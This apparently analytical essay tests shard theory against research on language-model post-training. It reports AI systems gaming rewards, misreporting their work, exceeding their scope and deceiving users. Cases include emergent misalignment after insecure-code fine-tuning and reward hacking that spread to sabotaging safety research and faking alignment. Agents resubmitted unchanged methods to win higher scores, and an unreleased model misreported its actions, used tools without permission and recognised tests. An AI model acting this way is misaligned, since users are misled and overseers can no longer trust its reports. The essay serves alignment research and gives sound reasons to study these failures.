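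For the early-lifetime mapping, the late arrival of feedback is a less serious problem than Pope's "absurd" suggests. Models still respond to feedback after trillions of tokens, sometimes very quickly. It is harder to explain why they lose what they learned from it so easily. A child who has learned to share her juice doesn't usually stop after a term of arithmetic, but Maini and colleagues' ordinary model lost much of its caution after a short course of arithmetic training. Their fine-tuning used examples rather than reward, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that ordinary post-training builds something weaker than a child's shards.

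## What feedback attaches to in a model that already has human concepts

According to shard theory, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, in contexts similar to the one where the reward came. For the baby with the juice pouch, that computation was a simple reflex, because she had nothing more elaborate. A language model that gets reward by cheating on a coding test already has concepts of cheating, clever shortcuts, obedient employees and villains. Any of these could have contributed to the cheating, and the model's behavior in other situations may depend on which of them training strengthens most.

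### From insecure code to bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. A follow-up paper, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment.

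The effect varies between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the fine-tuning on Olmo-32B in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and misbehaviour across their tests rose by only about 4 percentage points.

Betley and colleagues also trained two sets of control models. The first set was trained on secure code and stayed well behaved. The second set apparently did too, although it was trained on the same insecure answers as the original models. In its training data, the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request mattered because it explained the assistant's behaviour without any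 malicious intent.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a base model can write as a malicious character or a helpful one, and that training shifts it towards whichever better predicts the examples. If a malicious character would write a given flawed answer with probability p_m and a helpful one with probability p_h, then after n such examples the odds are:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{examples})}{P(\text{helpful}\mid\text{examples})}=\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}\left(\frac{p_m}{p_h}\right)^{n}$$

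If the malicious character is twice as likely as the other to write each answer, ten examples multiply the odds in favor of the malicious character by 1,024. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, both characters are equally likely to supply it, so the odds don't change. Gradient descent only loosely resembles this calculation, but the persona selection model makes much the same prediction.

### The features that carry the effect

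Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied what fine-tuning had strengthened inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on the model's activity while it processed pretraining text, then compared the features before and after fine-tuning the model on insecure code or on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects.

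"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" identifies the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters. Artificially raising its activity in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and lowering it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

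Wang and colleagues infer that the model learned these characters in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters because they make such answers more likely, and this also brings out the rest of each character's behaviour. In shard theory's terms, the computation that training strengthened was more like "write as this sort of person would" than "leave out the security check".

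Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Raising a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for likely sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Features found by studying a misaligned model might only reflect the effects of its fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing their effects with those of random directions. This makes it more likely that characters already in the model help cause misalignment to spread.

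However, the evidence points to several kinds of misalignment rather than a single switch between good and evil. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, raising the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while raising a satire feature did increase errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or invading privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ a lot in which behaviours have changed.

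Researchers also dispute how much of the effect involves malice. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports fine-tuning on harmless but odd preferences. After training on unusual aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) counted as misaligned, as did 47 of 1,039 (4.5 per cent) after training on scatological ones. Earlier work had reported 4.0 per cent after training on deliberately harmful code. Training on a strange preference may also make an ordinary helpful character less likely, in which case the explanation in terms of characters could still be right. But low rates like these are weak evidence that a model has learned anything specifically malicious.

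Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B but found it sensitive to superficial features of the data. At first, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to correct a misaligned model and even protect it from further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues' finding that about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that the change is shallow.

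### When models learn to cheat for reward

Fine-tuning on insecure code is imitation, so it contains no reinforcement events in the narrow sense. Reinforcement learning is a fairer test of shard theory. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers about code, health, law or cars, and it too became broadly misaligned in many of these cases. The reward was only a number, so it couldn't have passed on a malicious tone the way example texts could. The model sometimes adopted other characters in its written reasoning, including a "bad boy" persona.

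Reward hacking is a more realistic case. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a failing program appear to pass its tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in the company's own coding environments also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and fake agreement with their training. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but largely didn't develop the other behaviors.

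In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so cheating was the main way to succeed. They scored each model for misbehaviour such as deceiving users, blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system, and framing a colleague. Models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Models told in their training prompt that hacking counted as "aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

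Other teams found weaker effects. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, taught Olmo and GPT-OSS models to hack fairly reliably, but the misbehaviour spread inconsistently. In the setting where the prompt described the hacks, their most misaligned models had average misalignment rates of about 4 per cent for Olmo-7B and GPT-OSS-20B and 6 per cent for Olmo-32B. GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed. Giving the models permission to hack brought no clear benefit, though a reply in the comments on their post concedes that low rates and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret.

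Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that rewarding hacks led to almost no misbehavior beyond coding. They rewarded Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in a wide range of coding environments and, unlike the other teams, didn't tell the models what the hacks were. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it cheated. Both models went on to hack in new coding environments, though they often gave up after trying one trick. They behaved normally on tests of character. Yudelson and Ivanov infer that the models had learned a set of strategies rather than a general disposition.

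That is close to what shard theory would predict. Both models could have become broadly misaligned, since they did when the team fine-tuned them on examples instead. OpenAI's own experiment had an intermediate result. Wang and colleagues report that a model rewarded for hacking real coding tasks scored zero on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight.

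It isn't clear why the results differ. Perhaps a model told about "reward hacking" in advance connects its own cheating with what people have written about rogue AIs, while a model that finds a trick by chance learns only that trick. The models and training methods also differ. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post reports that several earlier attempts to produce the effect with reinforcement learning failed and went unpublished, so the published record may overstate it.

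### What the documents could not change

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers then favored hacking, including in debates and when it judged its own hacks. But when it later learned to hack for reward, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55.

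The documents that did work described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a connection the original model didn't make. After the same reinforcement learning, the model judged actions by their consequences in many more of its answers to ethical questions, although the reward had nothing to do with ethics. Neither the documents nor the reward had this effect alone.

This is the most useful result for shard theory, because it shows that reward can strengthen something the model learned from text. Jose and Stastny suggest that new documents can create an association but can't easily override one that pretraining already built, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, and their documents amounted to a tiny fraction of its pretraining data. Their results still imply that to predict how rewarding a behaviour will affect a model's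 other behaviour, a developer needs to know what the model already associates with the rewarded behaviour.

### Narrow triggers and broad effects

Even when misbehaviour spreads to many subjects, it can depend on narrow cues. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when it was a road trip.

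The team found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the resulting models general questions, either in the usual way or with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, usual format | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
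| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

This fits shard theory's emphasis on context well. The conversations taught the models to be helpful in chat, and the bad behaviour stayed attached to contexts that looked like code. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, mixed insecure code with secure code and found mild misalignment on general questions once three-quarters of the code was insecure. Their training data had no obvious cue to separate good behaviour from bad, although they also used different questions and a stricter grader.

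The cues can be quite superficial. In the experiment where users asked for flawed code for teaching, the models had not seemed misaligned. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o almost never did.

Inoculation prompting, which uses prompts that excuse bad behaviour during training, has the same weakness. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a training prompt that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented misbehaviour from spreading from insecure code, while one that mentioned being "evil" worked less well. The prompt "You write secure code" could still bring out the misbehaviour after training. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports that an instruction works better the more strongly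 it produces the unwanted behaviour before training. This suggests that the instruction works by accounting for the behaviour, which leaves less for training to change. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) also finds that pairing the same examples with different contexts substantially changes which behaviours spread.

Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary data with 90 questions whose answers, such as a favourite composer, matched Hitler's biography. They trained GPT-4.1 on these with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After training, the model almost never said its name was Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. It also did so fairly often when told never to adopt an unexpected character, which means the opposite but uses many of the same words.

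Framing changes what a model learns, but the meaning of the excuse doesn't always explain the change. The prompt may account for some of the effect by acting as a cue, much as the sight of a juice pouch activates the juice-shard. Shard theory explains these narrow triggers better than a theory in which training changes the whole model's character.

Shard theory has more trouble explaining what happens once a trigger is present. The poisoned fish recipes contained no examples of how to answer someone who was bored. A defender could say that the shard formed around a concept, as the juice-shard did, and that a concept such as "villain" covers a lot of behaviour. This extension is reasonable, but the theory then depends on knowing which concept the feedback will reinforce. In a language model, the likely concepts come from pretraining, which the theory barely covers.

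### Influence from the top down

Research on human learning raises a similar objection. People learn not only from reward but also by remembering facts, accepting explanations and making conscious plans, and these can influence their behaviour from the top down. Past reward may draw a dieter's attention to a juice carton, but she can follow her plan and drink water instead. If a friend then persuades her that dieting is bad for her mental health, she may change what she does at breakfast, in restaurants and at parties without having been rewarded in any of those places. Much of what guides such plans comes from other people, and conscious thought can connect experiences from very different contexts. If so, human values are less tied to particular contexts than shard theory suggests.

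Shard theory can accommodate some of this, since Pope allows for shards that plan ahead to keep others inactive. Top-down control also has limits, as abandoned diets show. But in shard theory the planning shards grew out of reward too, whereas the dieter changed her mind because of an argument. A full account of human values would have to explain how one conversation can alter behaviour in so many settings.

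Persona features play a somewhat similar role in language models. Wang and colleagues note that many of them respond to long stretches of a document rather than to particular words, so a change in one can affect many separate choices. This influence is top-down, though it needn't involve anything like conscious reflection.

Models' explicit beliefs have had much less influence on what they learn from reward than their actions and existing associations have. Llama's stated approval of hacking didn't stop its misbehaviour from spreading. Yudelson and Ivanov instead told their models partway through training that hacking was "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". The models hacked less for a short time, then went back to it, and never mentioned the warning.

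### Would one lie make a child dishonest?

Suppose a girl who has already had her juice tells her grandfather that she hasn't, and he gives her another pouch. According to shard theory, the reward should strengthen whatever led her to lie. If she was thinking only about juice and her grandfather, she may try the same lie on him again. But if she was thinking that adults believe anything she tells them, she could start lying about other things too, such as homework and broken vases.

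Now suppose she wins the juice by bluffing in a card game. She has again been rewarded for saying something false, but her parents wouldn't expect her to become a liar, because everyone playing understands that bluffing is allowed. This resembles the request for flawed code in a security class. In both people and models, how a rewarded act generalizes probably depends on how the learner understands it, and a child's understanding comes partly from what others have told her about lying.

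An experiment on lying by Dubiński and colleagues shows where the comparison fails. They had GPT-4.1 write obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to treat every other request truthfully and helpfully. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers with the same instruction. When they gave it that instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on another model's wrong answers raised the figure to 21.6 per cent. The lying spread beyond trivia even though the instruction expressly ruled that out. Under similar instructions with a different meaning, the model trained on its own answers behaved well.

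A child who understood the rules of the card game would probably separate bluffing in the game from lying elsewhere better than the models did. She has often been thanked for telling the truth, and her family would object if she started bluffing at dinner. She has also heard about villains, but she hasn't practised speaking as thousands of them, which a base model in effect has. But the models learned from thousands of examples, and nobody objected to any of them. A child who was given juice for each of several thousand lies might well become dishonest in general, though she probably wouldn't start praising dictators.

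## What post-training tests under each mapping

When a model trained on flawed code starts praising dictators, the implications for shard theory depend on which mapping is right and which part of the theory is being tested. The result seems to count against the hope that simple feedback will give an AI decent values, but the feedback drew on characters the model had learned from text, and a baby starts with no such characters.

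### Three claims

Post-training might test three claims that shard theorists make:

- The growth claim: reward builds values that the learner didn't have before.
- The context claim: a value influences decisions mainly in situations like those in which reward built it.
- The optimistic claim: simple, imperfect feedback reliably produces the values the trainer intended.

One result can support some of these claims and count against another. Suppose a model earns reward by cheating on coding tests, and afterwards cheats on other coding tests but nowhere else. This fits the growth and context claims, but it counts against the optimistic claim because the developers wanted working code. A result can also fit the optimistic claim and count against the growth claim. If a base model can already write as a helpful character and feedback only selects that character, the developers get the values they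 intended, but reward didn't grow them.

Growth is hard to observe in a model. The baby got her first sip of juice by luck, then came to seek juice in more situations and by more means. To show similar growth in a model, researchers would have to find it pursuing something in new situations and by new means, and rule out that it had simply learned to do so from text about people who do the same.

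Because the optimistic claim includes the word "reliably", it is about how often attempts succeed, and a single good result can't establish it. Pope's hope also concerns only human-like values. He told AXRP that he somewhat doubts anyone could align an AI to an arbitrary goal. A failure to teach a model honesty would therefore be better evidence against his view than a failure to teach it a rule that no person lives by.

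### Which claims each mapping puts to the test

| Mapping | Growth claim | Context claim | Optimistic claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early lifetime learning | Yes, on a learner that gets reward late | Yes, with the same reservation | Yes, with the same reservation |
| Innate structure | No: shard theory doesn't describe such a learner | Only whether reward changes an existing disposition in some contexts and not others | Only whether feedback can redirect an existing disposition |
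| Cultural inheritance | Hardly: the values formed in the writers | Only which cues bring out which inherited value | Only whether feedback selects the intended value |
| No single counterpart | For behaviour with little precedent in the text | Where the contexts come from the feedback rather than the text | Where the feedback is about as simple as human reward circuitry |

Under the early-lifetime mapping, post-training can test all three claims, though only the stages that use reward provide evidence about growth. Because the reward comes so late, a defender can blame any failure on the delay. That excuse is legitimate only if the defender says beforehand how much difference the delay should make.

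If pretraining supplies innate structure, post-training shows how reward changes a learner quite unlike the newborn that shard theory describes. That is worth knowing, but it would be a poor test of the theory, because the learner already has much of what the theory says a newborn must learn.

Under the cultural mapping, post-training can show developers whether feedback selects the values they wanted. They learn little about how values grow, unless feedback produces a value that hardly any writer had. The claim about context is also hard to test, because people write differently in a court judgment than in a message to a friend. A model trained on that text may behave differently in the two settings even if reward had no effect.

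If pretraining has no single counterpart in human development, different post-training experiments test different things. The optimistic claim, for example, is modelled on crude innate reward. A program that checks whether code runs is about as simple as a sugar detector, and its result doesn't depend on anything the model has read. A reward model built from a language model has biases from its own pretraining, so an experiment that uses one matches innate reward less closely.

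### A calculation with invented numbers

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a result should change someone's mind. The numbers here are invented, and only the pattern matters.

Let C be the optimistic claim, with a starting probability of 0.5. Suppose that if C is true, a post-trained model has a 0.8 chance of behaving well. Let q be the chance that it behaves well if C is false. Then:

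$$P(C \mid \text{good}) = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + q} \qquad\qquad P(C \mid \text{bad}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + (1 - q)}$$

The mappings differ in q. On the early-lifetime mapping, the base model has no values, so if feedback doesn't reliably supply them, good behaviour is partly luck, and q might be 0.4. On the cultural mapping, the model may behave well because it writes like the people who wrote its training text, most of whom were reasonably decent, so q might be 0.7. On the innate-structure mapping, the model has a settled disposition from pretraining, which might be steadier still, so q might be 0.75.

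| Mapping | q | Probability of C after good behaviour | Probability of C after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early lifetime learning | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Cultural inheritance | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Innate structure | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

If a model learned enough in pretraining that it would probably have behaved well anyway, its good behaviour after post-training is little evidence of what the feedback did.

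Failure is also weaker evidence against C on the innate-structure mapping, because it counts against C only to the extent that it is more likely when C is false. On the early-lifetime mapping, a model fails 60 per cent of the time if C is false and 20 per cent of the time if C is true, a ratio of three to one. On the innate-structure mapping, it fails 25 per cent of the time if C is false and 20 per cent if C is true, so failure is nearly as likely either way. If q reached 0.8, the two rates would be equal and no result could change the probability of C.

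Keeping the 0.8 fixed on the cultural mapping may be too generous. A base model has learned from villains as well as decent people, so feedback could go wrong in it even if crude reward works well in children. If that lowered the 0.8 to 0.7, the two chances would be equal, and post-training would again be no evidence about C.

Under the no-counterpart view, q depends on how common a value is in text. Politeness is common, so a model might well be polite whatever effect the feedback had. For a value that few people have written about, q would be closer to 0.4, and the result would be stronger evidence.

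### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

Post-training had a notable success in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten common faults in small open models, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

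The scores measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the training closed. Going from 40 to 70 out of 100, for example, closes half the gap. The team combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

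For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the fault in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while human researchers' ideas closed 20 per cent, though the researchers had no chance to revise them.

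On the early-lifetime mapping, this looks like ten confirmations of the optimistic claim. But each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods. Suppose, to invent another number, that each method had only a 1 per cent chance of working and that the attempts were independent. The chance that at least one would work is then:

$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 0.78$$

A search can thus succeed most of the time even when a typical attempt fails. This holds even though the real attempts weren't independent, since the agents read each other's results. The feedback wasn't very simple either. When the team let agents optimise for just one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which is mild evidence against the optimistic claim as Pope would put it.

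A shard theorist could fairly reply that evolution spent far longer than 48 hours searching for reward circuitry that works in people, so developers should be allowed a search too. The optimistic claim then becomes that some simple feedback works and that a search can find it. This claim is easier to defend but less reassuring, because a search needs some way to recognise success.

The winning methods fit the cultural mapping best. The team didn't allow agents to copy answers from a stronger model, and 74 per cent of all the methods trained the target model on its own outputs. For sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own answers in which it hadn't given in to the user. A model that can produce such answers already has the behaviour, and training makes it more common. If a rule selected the answers, the method resembles STaR and would count as reinforcement even on the narrow reading.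 Even then, it reinforced a complete and fluent behaviour, unlike a baby's first reach.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. The early version had already received some supervised training on relevant data, and Claude Sonnet 5 was optimising for this kind of audit. Even so, such a small set of examples is unlikely to have created ten values from scratch.

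Pope's view makes the success less informative. He told AXRP that developers who can express what they want in a loss function can usually get it, given enough scale and training. He worries instead about what nobody thought to measure, as in his comparison with copying a painting. He should therefore expect good scores on known faults whether or not the optimistic claim is true. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that automated alignment research could look compelling while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

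Chen and colleagues limited that danger by choosing faults with established tests. Their paper's title restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that restriction. They didn't check whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and earlier experiments suggest they might not always.

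The agents doing the research were also post-trained models. Monitoring found cheating, which Anthropic presumably hadn't intended, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

### The Astra model that OpenAI held back

The next month, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model deceived users more than its predecessor did, at times misreporting what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

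Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the predecessor never went beyond its authorised target in a new test of difficult or impossible tasks. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards. So post-training had apparently taught one model to stay within bounds, but a closely related model then did worse.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's article, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on a possible reason. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up lazily when a task gets hard, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy.

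A shard theorist could say that reward for finishing tasks had strengthened the model's persistence, which then outweighed its deference whenever it met an obstacle. This is plausible, but almost any account of training would predict some conflict between the two. Neither Reuters nor Mint traces the problem to a particular stage of training, so the case offers little evidence for the growth or context claims.

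It bears more directly on the optimistic claim, though the two regressions don't count equally. People learn in childhood not to lie about what they have done, and honesty is the sort of value Pope hoped crude feedback would produce. Which outside services an assistant may use without asking is a more specialised matter, closer to an employer's rule than to a human value.

The mappings then lead to different conclusions. Under the early-lifetime mapping, feedback failed to build honesty properly, so confidence in the optimistic claim should fall a good deal. Under the cultural mapping, the pretraining text has many people who exaggerate their progress to a boss, and feedback that rewarded finished work may have selected for that behavior. Under the innate-structure mapping, feedback failed to redirect a disposition that no child has.

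The names GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra suggest, but don't establish, that the two models share a base model. If they do, its contribution would be the same in both, so the regression would have to come from later training. That would make the comparison between them more useful than either result alone.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

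The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which complicates every test of the optimistic claim. If values are as contextual as shard theory holds, a model could learn to behave well mainly in situations that look like evaluations, and developers would mistake this tendency for the value they wanted.

As an exercise, applying the invented numbers to one success and one failure lowers the probability of the optimistic claim to 0.40 under the early-lifetime mapping, 0.43 under the cultural mapping and 0.46 under the innate-structure mapping. It falls under all three because a claim about reliability makes a failure more surprising than a success. But neither real case was simply good or bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues selected their winners, and GPT-6.1 Astra missed a standard that OpenAI had set for itself.

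### Choosing a mapping after the result

This freedom to choose a mapping leaves shard theory open to the charge that it is unfalsifiable, since a theory that can fit every outcome of post-training predicts none of them. If post-training goes well, a shard theorist can call it childhood and count the result as evidence for the theory. If it goes badly, the same person can say that pretraining had already supplied the values, or that no child gets reward so late, and keep the theory unchanged.

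The invented numbers show what is wrong with the practice. Take someone who has no idea which of the three mappings is right and gives each a probability of one third, whether or not C is true. The average q is then about 0.62. Good behaviour should raise her confidence in C from 0.5 to 0.56, and bad behaviour should lower it to 0.34. Suppose that she instead waits for the result, then cites the early-lifetime mapping if it is good and the innate-structure mapping if it is bad. She will end at 0.67 or 0.44. On her own assumptions the chance of a good result is about 0.71, so before any training begins she can expect to finish at:

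$$0.71 \times 0.67 + 0.29 \times 0.44 \approx 0.60$$

She started at 0.5, so even before learning anything, she expects to become more confident. If she had averaged over the mappings, the same calculation would have given 0.5, as it should.

The charge is fair against that way of arguing, but shard theorists can avoid it by committing to a mapping in advance. Pope partly did this in 2023, three years before either of these cases, when he put the early-lifetime mapping on record, so he can't switch to the innate-structure mapping whenever a model misbehaves. But he also noted then that reward comes late, and he didn't say which results this would excuse.

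Chen and colleagues used a procedure that would close this gap. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper without results, which the system then froze so that nobody could revise the reasoning afterwards. A shard theorist could register a prediction in the same way, stating the mapping, the claim, the expected chances of success and the result that would count as a failure. Those who think pretraining has no single counterpart most need to do this, since they could otherwise decide after the fact which properties had to match.

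Researchers can also use independent evidence to choose a mapping. Before a base model gets any feedback, they can measure whether it already favours the value in question and how consistently it does so across prompts. If it favours the value strongly, later good behaviour is weak evidence that the value grew during post-training, and researchers can agree on this in advance.

If the innate-structure mapping is correct, post-training results could neither refute nor support shard theory, so a defender couldn't use the mapping to dismiss unfavorable results while still citing favorable ones. Because the theory is about people, evidence would then have to come from children, or from artificial learners that resemble children more closely than language models do.

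### Fairer tests

Researchers could build such a learner by training it on both prediction and reward from the start. They could place an untrained network in a simulated room, have it predict what it will see next, and reward it whenever it drinks juice. Its movements would affect what it saw, as a baby's do. A few built-in reflexes, such as turning towards bright objects, would help it find its first reward by chance.

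If the growth claim is right, the network should start by reaching crudely for juice and later fetch juice that is behind it, as its model of the room improves. Researchers could test the context claim by checking whether the network ignores juice in rooms unlike those where it got reward. They could test the optimistic claim by repeating the training with hundreds of different starting weights and counting how often the network comes to pursue juice rather than anything orange.

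A twin network should receive the same amount of reward, but only after it has finished learning to predict. Earlier comparisons of early and late feedback mostly changed the amount along with the timing. If the twins end up with the same values, the late start of post-training is a poor explanation for its failures. However, an experiment with only a room and some juice would provide little evidence about values such as fairness or loyalty.

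Another design keeps the language model but removes value-laden content from its training text. Complete removal probably isn't feasible, because praise, blame and advice appear in most writing. Removal can also take out concepts, and a model that has never read about friends has no concept of a friend for reward to attach to. If feedback then failed, researchers couldn't tell whether the model had lacked the value or the concept.

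Removing a single value would be more practical. For example, developers could keep descriptions of people dividing food but delete every judgement about whether the division was fair, along with stories in which greedy people come to a bad end. A control model would lose the same amount of unrelated text. Before giving either model any feedback, researchers should confirm that the stripped model can still recognise an equal division and doesn't already prefer one. Both models would then get the same simple reward for dividing things equally in one setting, such as meals. If the stripped model went on to divide money and chores equally too, the reward would have produced a value that the text hadn't supplied. If only the control model did so, the wider value probably came from the people who wrote the text.

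The easiest design to run applies the same feedback to several base models. The studies of reward models that favour love or freedom came close to this, but their feedback may have had little bearing on the difference between the two. A better experiment would target a value on which the base models clearly differ and apply several different sets of feedback about that value to every base model. The results would show whether the finished models resemble one another whenever they share feedback, which would make feedback the main influence, or whenever they share a base model, which would make pretraining the main influence.

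Most of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed train a model on its own outputs, so the same method produces different training text for each base model. To give each model the same feedback, researchers should therefore score all the models' answers by the same rule. That rule should be a simple program or a panel of people, not a reward model with its own biases.

Researchers should test the finished models in situations unlike those in the feedback, including some where acting on the value means giving something up, and repeat the tests after training the models on an unrelated subject. Agreement on the original questions alone would be weak evidence, since feedback could have built the same value in both models, or their different inherited characters could have happened to favor the same answer.
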